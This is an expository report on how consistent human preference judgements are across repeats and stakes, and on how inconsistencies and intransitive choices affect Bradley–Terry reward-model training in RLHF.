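# Consistency of human preference judgements across stakes, and its effect on reward-model training data

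## What does it mean for judgements to fit a single utility, and why do reward models assume it?

A reward model is trained on human judgements to score outputs, usually a chatbot's answers. Developers use the scores to train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgements come from raters, whom a developer pays, directly or through a contractor, to mark which output is better or how good a single output is.

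To turn those marks into scores, the standard method assumes that each answer has one underlying value and that every judgement is a noisy reading of it. This assumption allows for random slips but not for regular contradictions. If people regularly prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or apply one standard to trivial matters and another to grave ones, then no single set of values lies behind their marks, and the scores describe something else. Much of the evidence on how consistent human choices are comes from economists and psychologists, who had studied the question for decades before anyone trained a reward model.

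### Order and size

A utility function gives each option a number so that the preferred option always has the higher number. Suppose somebody looking for a flat prefers the one by the park (A) to the one above the bakery (B), and B to the one beside the motorway (C). The numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit these preferences, and so do 100, 2 and 1. For such numbers to exist, the person must be able to compare any two of the flats, and the preferences must be transitive, meaning that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. No numbers fit somebody who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because A's number would have to be higher than itself.

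Numbers of this kind show which option is better, but not by how much. The classic way to measure that in economics is with a gamble. For example, the flat-hunter could choose between getting B for certain and tossing a coin for A or C. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for A, B and C rank the flats in the same order as 10, 1 and 0, and the coin toss is worth 5 in both cases. But she takes B in the first case, where it is worth 9, and tosses the coin in the second, where B is worth only 1.

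John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, their choices maximise the expected utility of a single function. The conditions are completeness (any two gambles are comparable), transitivity, continuity (roughly, a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed) and independence (mixing the same third prospect into both gambles does not change which one the person prefers). The function fixes the relative sizes of the gaps in utility between outcomes, and only its zero point and unit are arbitrary. Lambert (2025) traces the roots of RLHF partly to economics in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from the accompanying course, Lambert names the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as the result RLHF relies on to justify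 a single score, and adds that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold in RLHF. That is a strong claim, and the experiments provide evidence on each condition separately.

There are two other ways to measure the size of a difference in utility. One is to collect graded judgements by asking people to rate an option on a scale or say how much better one option is than another. The other is to count how often a person picks one option over another. If somebody picks A over B nineteen times in twenty, but B over C only eleven times in twenty, it is natural to think that the gap between A and B is wider. Random utility models, in which choices come from fixed utilities plus random noise, make this idea exact, and reward models rely on it. Gambles, graded judgements and counts need not give the same sizes for the same person.

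### How developers collect the judgements

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual pipeline in three stages. First, developers take a language model trained on a large body of text and train it further on answers that people wrote. Second, the model produces several answers to each request, raters compare them, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Third, developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The second stage exists because good demonstrations are expensive and because qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to imitate. People also find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

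A single training record from this process holds only the request, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, in which somebody asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change and advised checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, but the record does not show whether this was because of its accuracy, caution or length. A preferred answer can also be a bad one, since both of the rater's options may have been wrong.

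Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a smaller commercial contract as worth about $500,000 and lasting about six weeks, with detailed written instructions and weekly deliveries. The buyer expects to discard much of the early data. Rating interfaces vary. Some offer two answers and a tie button, while others use a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so raters had to favour one answer. Developers reduced these ratings to a winner and a loser before training the reward model, as Lambert notes they also did in other projects. The model was therefore fitted only to which answer won, even where raters had stated how much better it was.

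Researchers prefer pairwise comparisons, which ask which of two options is better, partly because they are convenient and partly because they believe comparisons are more reliable than absolute scores. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) attributes the claim of greater reliability to work on several widely used methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more cautious about the labels, noting that people make these judgements under instructions and time pressure, within a culture, and on questions that may be ambiguous, and that two reasonable raters may disagree.

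### From wins and losses to scores

The rule that turns comparisons into scores dates from 1952 and carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The Bradley–Terry model is the random utility model in which the chance of choosing A over B is a logistic function of the difference between their utilities:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

When two options have equal utilities, the probability of choosing either is 50%. As the gap grows, the probability of choosing the one with higher utility approaches 100% without reaching it. This formula is the binary logit model of choice used in economics, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states.

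In a reward model the utilities are the outputs of a neural network. Developers typically take a language model, remove its last layer and put in its place one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all recorded comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_{\text{winner}} - u_{\text{loser}})}}$$

If the network gives both answers the same score, the loss on a comparison is 0.69. If it scores the winner 1.10 higher, the loss falls to 0.29, and if it scores the loser 1.10 higher, the loss rises to 1.39. Suppose A won 75 comparisons against B and lost 25. A gap of zero gives an average loss of 0.69. A gap of 3 in A's favour gives about 0.80, because the loss is very large on the 25 comparisons that B won. The average loss is lowest, about 0.56, at a gap of 1.10 in A's favour, where the predicted probability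 that A wins equals the observed 75%. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes training as adjusting the model's win probabilities "until they align with the empirical human win rates".

The figure 1.10 is the natural logarithm of 3, since 75 to 25 is odds of three to one. Suppose that B also beats C 75% of the time, which gives another gap of ln 3. Because the utilities are plain numbers, the gaps add, so A's utility is 2.20 above C's. That gap corresponds to odds of nine to one, so the model must predict that A beats C 90% of the time. This prediction could be checked by asking raters to compare A and C directly. If they chose A 60% of the time, or 99%, no three utilities would fit all the results. The exact prediction depends slightly on the logistic curve (bell-shaped noise would give 91%), but the gaps add because the model assumes a single utility.

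The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 50 to every score for a given request leaves each prediction unchanged, so the data cannot show whether the winner was excellent or only the better of two poor answers. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating a raw score as an absolute utility.

The size of a gap, meanwhile, comes entirely from how often people agree:

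| Share of raters choosing A over B | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

Raters can agree more about a trivial difference than about an important one. Suppose two medical answers differ only in a glaring spelling mistake, which 99% of raters mark down, and two others differ only in a dangerous but subtle dosing error, which 60% mark down. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the first pair a score gap of 4.60 and the second a gap of 0.41. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) explains that Bradley–Terry is a special case of a more general model, in which the noise around the difference in scores is logistic and has the same fixed scale for every pair. Harder comparisons violate this assumption because they produce more disagreement, which the fit cannot distinguish from a smaller difference in quality.

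A 75% share is ambiguous. It may mean that each rater wavers and picks A three times in four, or that three quarters of the raters always pick A and the rest never do. Both cases produce the same records for that pair, but they can produce different records for other pairs. When every rater has a firm, transitive order of A, B and C, and 75% prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the share who prefer A to C can be anything from 50% to 100%, depending on how the minorities order the remaining options. That share can therefore be far from the predicted 90% even though every rater is consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes the general point that pooling many raters does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the result depends on whom the developers asked and how they combined the answers.

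### Why accept the assumption?

Reward models assume a single utility mostly because the next stage, reinforcement learning, maximises an average reward, and an average requires sizes as well as an order. The usual objective also subtracts a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from the starting model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the solution, in which the ideal trained model produces each answer with its original probability multiplied by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 1, a score gap of 1.10 in A's favour triples the odds of A relative to B. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 59,000. An error in the size of a gap therefore changes the trained model's behaviour even when the order is right.

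Fitting also takes little compute and is familiar, since it amounts to logistic regression on differences between scores. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the comparisons in one step, without a separate reward model. But Raheja and Pochhi show that it still converts comparisons into scores by the Bradley–Terry rule, so it makes the same assumption. They hold that people violate both of the Bradley–Terry model's main assumptions in practice, which are that only differences in reward matter and that preferences are transitive.

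### Two meanings of "stakes"

People use "stakes" to mean two things. Outcome stakes are how much good, harm or money depends on the options being compared. Rater incentives are what the rater gains or loses depending on their answer.

Outcome stakes are low when someone picks a film for the evening and high when she picks a heart surgeon for her father. Incentives can differ even when the outcome stakes are the same. If a man asks his neighbour and his broker which of two pensions to buy, the choice has large consequences for him whichever of them he asks. The neighbour gains nothing from either answer, but the broker may earn a commission on one of the pensions.

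The same holds in rating work. A rater might compare two short poems about a goldfish, then two replies to a parent whose child has just swallowed bleach. The outcome stakes are much higher for the second pair, though the pay per comparison may well be the same. If the contractor then adds a bonus for matching an expert's verdict, the incentives rise for both pairs but the outcome stakes don't change.

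Experiments combine outcome stakes and incentives in different ways. A hypothetical question about saving ten thousand lives has very high outcome stakes but no incentives. When participants choose between gambles that the experimenter actually pays out, larger prizes raise both, so either could explain a change in behaviour between small and large prizes.

The standard loss has no term for how much is at stake. If 75% of raters prefer one goldfish poem over another, and 75% prefer one reply about bleach over another, the fitted reward gap is 1.10 in both cases, and both gaps count equally when training averages rewards over requests. A single utility covering small and large matters would need a wider gap for the bleach replies. Comparison data can produce that wider gap only if raters agree more often when more is at stake.

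### How the question came up in AI safety

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, describes a plan for aligning AI with human values: ask people many questions about what they want, train a model on the answers, and optimise the AI system against that model. Irving and Askell argued that if people answered reliably, the only remaining uncertainty would be technical. They did not expect reliable answers, because people have cognitive and ethical biases, often lack the knowledge a question calls for, and can think through only so much. On some questions, the correct answer also depends on the community. They therefore expected the quality of the answers to depend on how the questions were asked. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, published the same year under the same title, gave two examples from earlier research: including the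 word "morally" in a question can change how wrong people judge an act to be, and people can choose inconsistently between gambles when the task is complex.

Irving and Askell also expected the problem to grow, because AI systems would move into hiring, medicine and public policy, and because capable systems might give answers that sound right but are wrong in ways that are hard to spot. They worried about consequential tasks mainly because these demand more reasoning, and did not ask whether the same person applies the same values to small and large matters. The paper called for experiments and included some informal trials. It proposed using people in place of AI debaters because the systems of 2019 could not argue in natural language. Current systems can, but the questions about human judges still need to be answered by experiment.

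### Where human preferences enter training in 2026

Developers now use two other signals alongside human comparisons. In AI feedback, a model replaces the human rater and picks the better answer. When a program can check the result, such as a mathematical answer or code that must pass a test, developers can reward correctness directly or automatically build preference pairs from a right and a wrong solution.

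People still supply some of the judgements used in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, states that workers hired through data platforms help improve the company's models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning but does not separate human labels from model labels. It also states that the company may train on chats when users press a feedback button or otherwise allow it. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

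According to Lambert, developers use preferences for questions with no right answer, such as which poem is better, which explanation is clearer, or which tone is kinder. For those questions, there is no automatic check to catch raters' inconsistencies.

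## Do people give the same answer when asked again?

The most basic check on whether a judgement reflects an underlying value is test–retest consistency, which is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Other checks are hard to interpret without it. For example, someone who answers at random will sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by chance, so a cycle like this means little until researchers know how often that person repeats an answer.

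### Agreement with oneself and agreement with others

Agreement between raters is different from the consistency of each rater, since a split vote can come from people who waver or from people who hold firm but opposing views. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) note in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that research on crowdsourced judgements has standard measures of agreement between raters but has paid little attention to whether each rater is consistent.

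Participants in one study repeatedly chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In one pair, Patient A had an elderly dependant and had waited longer, while Patient B would gain 20 years of life to A's 10. Patient A received 52.9% of all choices, but the average participant chose their own favourite 86.4% of the time. A Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled answers gives a gap of only 0.12 between the patients, whereas a fit to one person who picks A 86.4% of the time gives 1.85. Most of the near-tie came from people disagreeing with each other rather than from individuals being undecided.

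The reverse cannot happen. If 99% of all answers favour the same patient, nearly everyone must be repeating the same choice.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Boerstler and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid research. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six pairs appeared in every session. The researchers designed three of them so that almost everyone would pick the same patient, and three so that people would disagree. They varied the patients' positions on the screen and the order of their characteristics to make repeated pairs harder to recognise. The analysis covers the 19 people in the first study and the 52 in the second who answered at least 300 questions.

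For each pair of patients, response stability is the percentage of presentations in which a person chose the patient they picked more often. Someone who picks one patient eight times out of ten scores 80%. In the second study, average stability was 99.0–99.6% on the uncontroversial pairs and 85.8–87.9% on the controversial ones. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. Stability on the pairs meant to be controversial was higher in the first study (89.7–95.3%), but only one of those pairs really divided people.

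These percentages make people look more consistent than they are. The score cannot fall below 50%, and someone choosing by coin toss would usually score higher than that, because one side tends to come up more often by luck. Over ten presentations, coin tosses average 62%, so a score of 86% is 24 points above chance rather than 36.

Haste does not seem to explain the changed answers. On all three controversial pairs in the second study, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair). Complexity alone does not explain the changes either. The patients in one uncontroversial pair differed on five characteristics, as many as in each controversial pair, but stability for that pair was still 99%.

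Answers did become less stable when the choice was close. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers, giving every characteristic a weight and every patient a total score. On the controversial pairs, people were more stable when their own weights put the two patients' scores further apart (a rank correlation of 0.54). A random utility model predicts this pattern, because the same amount of noise reverses a small difference more often than a large one. To that extent, the kidney data support the standard assumption.

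*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by many of the same researchers, analysed 404 people who completed at least three of up to five sessions, on average about two days apart. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. In the easiest pair, one characteristic favoured one patient and seven favoured the other, while in the hardest, four favoured each. Participants departed from their usual choice on 6–20% of presentations on average, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Over six presentations, someone choosing at random would depart from their usual choice 34% of the time on average, so 20% is more than half the rate expected by chance.

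The true rates of changed answers may be higher. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, about two thirds did not complete three sessions, and those who stayed may have been more conscientious. Some may also have recognised the repeated pairs. Still, the rates resemble those in a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, cited by Boerstler and colleagues, in which 8–20% of participants switched sides on a different moral question, whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

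All these choices had high outcome stakes, but they were hypothetical, and participants gained nothing from either answer. Every pair in the kidney studies concerned a life-saving transplant, so the results cannot show whether people are more consistent about serious matters than trivial ones.

### Does the whole decision rule shift?

Six repeated pairs are a small sample of anybody's views, so both teams also used the pairs that did not repeat. They fitted a separate decision rule to each session's answers, applied the rules from two sessions to the same large set of new pairs, and counted how often the predictions matched. Keswani and colleagues corrected this count for chance:

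$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{observed}}$ is the share of 10,000 random pairs on which both rules pick the same patient. $p_{\text{chance}}$ is the share on which they would match if each picked independently at its own overall rate. If two rules match on 90% of pairs and would match on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.8. A value of zero means that the rules from two sessions agree no more often than they would by chance.

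Two rules fitted to about 60 answers each will differ somewhat even if the person is perfectly consistent, because the sessions contain different pairs. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the size of this error by simulating a person who follows a fixed list of priorities without error. Rules fitted to different sessions of the simulated answers matched on 88–89% of new pairs, compared with about 80% for real participants. So more than half of the roughly 20% disagreement would appear even in a perfectly consistent person, and the remaining 8 or 9 percentage points come from the participants themselves.

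Rules fitted to two different people matched on 73–75% of pairs, only slightly less often than rules fitted to single sessions from the same person. This comparison understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the rules for different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions and so contain less sampling error than the single-session rules.

Keswani and colleagues did not simulate a consistent person for comparison, so the level of their scores is hard to interpret. They found that model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, which sampling error alone would not cause, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

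They then split participants at the median on each kind of stability and trained models to predict their choices. When a model was trained on some of one person's answers and tested on the rest, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a small language model trained on everyone's pooled answers, the difference was 5 points. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because if someone departs from their usual choice 20% of the time, a model that has learned that choice perfectly will still be wrong 20% of the time. A higher error rate therefore does not prove that the model learned the wrong preferences.

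### Choosing between chatbot answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest on a task closer to a rater's normal work than kidney allocation is. Participants compared two chatbot answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. The chatbot had access to stored facts about the participant for only one of the answers. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

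| First judgement | Same answer preferred on repeat | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The kidney results suggest that strong preferences are more stable than weak ones, which is plausible, but the sample is too small to establish it. If the comparisons are treated as independent, the 95% interval is about 60% to 84% for "much better" and about 41% to 74% for "slightly better". The real uncertainty is larger, because all the answers came from only ten people.

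The scale had an "about the same" option, and a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" appears to count as a failure to repeat, which would lower the measured consistency even though the shift is small. The researchers also selected pairs whose answers differed substantially, which raises the measured consistency, so consistency on ordinary pairs could be lower.

Comparing the 68% directly with the kidney figures also makes it look worse than it should. The 68% is how often two answers match, while response stability is how often a person's answer matches their most common one. A person who picks the same patient 86% of the time gives matching answers on two occasions only 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). The researchers still considered the "slightly better" judgements too unreliable for testing their reward model, and tested it only on pairs marked "much better".

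### Scoring similar things twice

In public feedback datasets, the same rater seldom sees the same output twice. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets for the closest equivalent to a repeat rating. People scored chatbot answers in PRISM, while in PluriHarms 100 people rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100.

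The researchers used a program to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and matched prompts whose embeddings were close. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the same rater's two scores differed by 15 points or more. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). One PRISM rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a friendly offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

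That example is a real repeat, but the percentages mostly don't measure repeated judgements of the same answer. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, but the chatbot's answers were identical in only 65. In the other 71, the rater was scoring two different answers, and different scores may have been correct. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. A much wider search in the paper's appendix, with the same similarity threshold, gives 54.9%.

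Forty-four of the repeats were exact, with the same prompt, answer and model. They can't be used to calculate how often raters were inconsistent, because the researchers had selected only repeats with scores at least 15 points apart, and the paper does not report how many exact repeats received similar scores. The matching also ignored the earlier conversation. One rater gave 100 and then 50 to the same polite reply to a thank-you, but such a reply may deserve a lower score if the advice before it was poor.

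In PluriHarms, no rater saw the same prompt twice. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, raters scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 observations. The paper classes these as consistent when it examines the effect of wording, but also counts them among the 240 inconsistent observations in its headline figure.

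One researcher judged that the other three pairs made the same request in different words. On these, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. This is more useful evidence than the 35.7%, though raters saw a reworded request rather than the same one again. The rate was 5% for a pair of harmless questions about bank executives' education and 24% for a pair of technical requests for dangerous help. The average scores for the two dangerous requests also differed by 15 points, so the raters as a group may have seen a difference that the researcher did not.

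### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. If that is right, inconsistency changes which outputs a developer treats as harmful. However, they measured inconsistency differently here. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variance of a rater's scores within a theme by the variance expected in random sets of the same rater's scores. A high ratio counts as inconsistency. But a theme can contain both mild and severe prompts, and a careful rater who distinguishes between them will have a higher ratio than one who gives them all the same score.

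The half of the raters with lower ratios gave harm scores that averaged 13.19 points higher than the other half's. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient. A ceiling on the scale could produce the same link without any inconsistency. Suppose two raters rank every prompt identically and always repeat their scores, but the stricter one scores everything 40 points higher, up to the maximum of 100. In a severe theme, the lenient rater gives 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, while the stricter one gives 90 once and 100 four times, so the stricter rater's scores hardly vary. In a mild theme, the lenient rater gives 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the stricter one gives 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80.

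With two severe themes for every mild one, the average ratio is 0.31 for the lenient rater and 0.23 for the stricter one. Dividing by each rater's overall variance does not remove the effect. With equal numbers of severe and mild themes, the two ratios are almost the same, so a ceiling matters only if many themes lie near the top of the scale. Nobody has shown how much of the actual correlation (−0.65) the ceiling explains. A retest with identical prompts would avoid the problem.

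The flipped labels come from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the labels of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The paper does not explain how these counts lead to 18.6%. It also lacks a comparison with a random half of the raters, which would show how many labels flip by chance on prompts that divide people evenly.

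According to the abstract, filtering moves average ratings by over 13 points, but that is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### Noise, a changed mind or no opinion

People may answer differently the second time because they made a mistake, changed their minds, or never had an opinion. Random mistakes tend to average out over many answers, but if people change their minds, a developer has to decide whether to train on the earlier or the later view. An answer from somebody with no opinion carries no information about that person's values, even though it looks like any other answer in the data.

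Ghafouri and colleagues sorted their 44 exact repeats into four types:

- **Non-attitudes** (25 cases) are answers from people who have no real preference. The greeting is their main example.
- **Constructed preferences** (14) are judgements that people put together on the spot from whatever stands out. One rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive.
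- **Measurement artefacts** (4) come from misreading or confusion. One rater gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that merely repeated the question.
- **Genuine but unsettled preferences** (1) are real views that have not yet become firm.

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 reported low correlations between the answers the same people gave to some political questions at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues assigned the types largely by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 inconsistent ratings of generic exchanges were classed as non-attitudes. They did not observe what their raters were thinking, so a lapse of attention, or a change in what the rater took the scale to mean, could also have produced the three scores for the greeting. The researchers acknowledge that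 different mental processes can produce the same pattern of scores.

The kidney studies collected better data for separating slips from changes of mind, but their response stability score ignores the order of the answers. Somebody who picks Patient A in the first five sessions and Patient B in the last five scores 50%, and so does somebody who alternates. Comparing answers within a session would also help, because if people change their minds between sessions, two answers from the same session should match more often than two from different sessions. Keswani and colleagues, and Boerstler and colleagues in their second study, showed each repeated pair twice per session, but the stability score pools all the answers.

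Keswani and colleagues looked for changes of mind in the fitted rules instead. People with stable answers came to rely on fewer characteristics over time. The researchers note that this could be due to fatigue, which would make the earlier answers the better guide, or to views becoming clearer with practice, which would favour the later ones. Among people unstable on both measures, the total shift in the weights grew strongly from session to session. But that total is a sum of squared changes, so it can only grow, and random slips would also increase it.

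The prediction errors for the same group are better evidence of real change. In three of the four sessions tested, models trained on one session made more errors as more questions passed, whereas constant noise would have left the error rate flat.

Indifference is harder to detect. Boerstler and colleagues note that a person who thinks two patients have equal claims may choose differently each time while following a stable rule. Repeated choices alone cannot distinguish this person from someone who has no view about kidney allocation. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to many answers from either person gives the two patients nearly equal scores. This is correct for the indifferent person, but it wrongly implies that the other judged the patients equal. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons, because choices alone do not show why an answer changed.

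## Do a person's choices form one consistent order?

A person can give the same answer every time a question is repeated and still have no utility function, because their preferences may form a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A). Collecting more data does not remove such a cycle.

### How a sensible rule produces a cycle

Suppose a rater scores three chatbot answers on three qualities, with 3 as the best score.

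| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rater then chooses the answer in each pair that scores higher on more qualities. A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. The rater has applied the rule correctly and will produce the same cycle again. The cycle arises because the rule ignores the size of each win. A leads C by two points on accuracy, while C leads A by one point each on clarity and brevity. A rater who added up the scores would give every answer 6, a three-way tie.

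In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky described another rule with the same result. He imagined an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable, so the employer ignores gaps of less than 3 points and takes the more experienced candidate instead. Suppose three candidates score 120, 122 and 124, and the lower scorers have more experience. The employer prefers 120 to 122 and 122 to 124, because those gaps are too small to count, but prefers 124 to 120.

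Both rules compare options one quality at a time and then combine the results. Tversky proved that with three or more qualities, this method is guaranteed to avoid cycles only if every difference counts in strict proportion to its size. If a rater discounts small differences in even one quality, such as tone, some set of options will produce a cycle, though the rater may never see those options.

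### Transitivity when choices vary

Because people don't always repeat their choices, researchers restate transitivity in terms of probabilities. Write $P_{AB}$ for the chance that a person chooses A over B, and suppose that $P_{AB}$ and $P_{BC}$ are both at least one half. Three standard conditions then limit $P_{AC}$, and the Bradley–Terry model fixes it exactly:

| Condition | Requirement | If $P_{AB}$ = 75%, $P_{BC}$ = 75% | If $P_{AB}$ = 80%, $P_{BC}$ = 90% |
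|---|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | $P_{AC} \ge \frac{1}{2}$ | at least 50% | at least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | $P_{AC} \ge \min(P_{AB}, P_{BC})$ | at least 75% | at least 80% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | $P_{AC} \ge \max(P_{AB}, P_{BC})$ | at least 75% | at least 90% |
| Bradley–Terry | odds multiply | exactly 90% | exactly 97% |

A person might choose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, because the majority choices still rank A above B and B above C. They violate the moderate and strong conditions, and therefore the Bradley–Terry model. Any model with one fixed utility per option and the same noise in every comparison implies the strong condition, because the utility gap between A and C is at least as wide as the gap between A and B or between B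 and C.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky used five gambles to look for cycles. The first paid $5.00 with a 7 in 24 chance of winning. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less and raised the chance by 1 in 24, so the last paid $4.00 with an 11 in 24 chance. The cards showed the chance as a black sector on a disc, without numbers, so the chances of neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles but the better chance between the first and last.

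Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles and played some of the chosen gambles for money. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five significantly by his test, but the test relied on the wrong statistical distribution. When Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data with the correct one in 1985, only one violation remained significant (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011, *Transitivity of Preferences*). The first participant preferred the bigger prize in 75–85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but preferred the $5.00 gamble to the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. Another participant said in an interview that he went by payoff when the gambles were close and by probability when they were far apart, and he doubted that this could lead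 to a cycle.

Even on Tversky's own figures, the experiment shows that researchers can produce cycles but doesn't show how common they are, because Tversky chose both the people and the gambles to produce them. The spacing of the gambles also mattered. When 36 other students tried three sets in a single session, 13 met the screening criterion on the original set, but only 6 did on a set with wider gaps between the chances of winning.

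In a second experiment, Tversky screened 36 students and gave 15 of them profiles of college applicants, tailored to each student's earlier choices. Cycles appeared in 30.7% of sets of three applicants, compared with 19.9% expected under weak stochastic transitivity. Choosing by coin toss would give 25%, so the rate alone is not striking. Two other results are better evidence. The employer's rule, which ignores small gaps, predicted a rate of 30.2%, and every violation in the gambling experiment ran in the direction Tversky had predicted.

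### Changing orders can look like a cycle

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that even a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity does not show that anyone has cyclic preferences. They describe a professor who teaches in three classrooms and meets students at one of three places, A, B or C. Given two of these places, she chooses the one nearer to the room where she has just taught. From nearest to farthest, the places are in the order ABC from one classroom, BCA from another and CAB from the third. If she uses each classroom equally often, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. Her majority choices therefore form a cycle, although her preferences are transitive on every occasion.

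Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested whether any mixture of transitive orders could have produced a person's choices. Whenever an order puts C above A, it must also put B above A or C above B. So C cannot beat A more often than those two reversals happen in total, which gives the triangle inequality:

$$P_{AB} + P_{BC} - P_{AC} \le 1$$

The professor's choices give exactly 1 and pass. The case of 75%, 75% and 60% gives 0.90 and also passes. A person could produce these percentages by holding the order ABC on 60% of occasions, BCA on 15%, CAB on 15% and CBA on 10%. Choosing A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but gives 1.10 and fails, so no mixture of transitive orders can produce those choices.

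When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight participants, only one failed by a statistically significant margin. The first participant shows how someone whose majority choices form a cycle can still pass. A person with a transitive order can prefer the $4.00 gamble to the $5.00 one only by reversing at least one of the four choices between neighbours. This participant reversed those choices 25%, 15%, 20% and 15% of the time. These rates add up to 75%, which is the highest rate at which a mixture of transitive orders would lead the participant to choose the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one. The participant chose it 85% of the time, which is two choices in twenty above the limit, and chance could easily explain that difference.

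They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in three sets of five gambles. One set was an updated version of Tversky's, and another had gift certificates for things like sandwiches or film rentals as prizes. Two of the 54 data sets violated the test significantly, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold, and both came from the same student.

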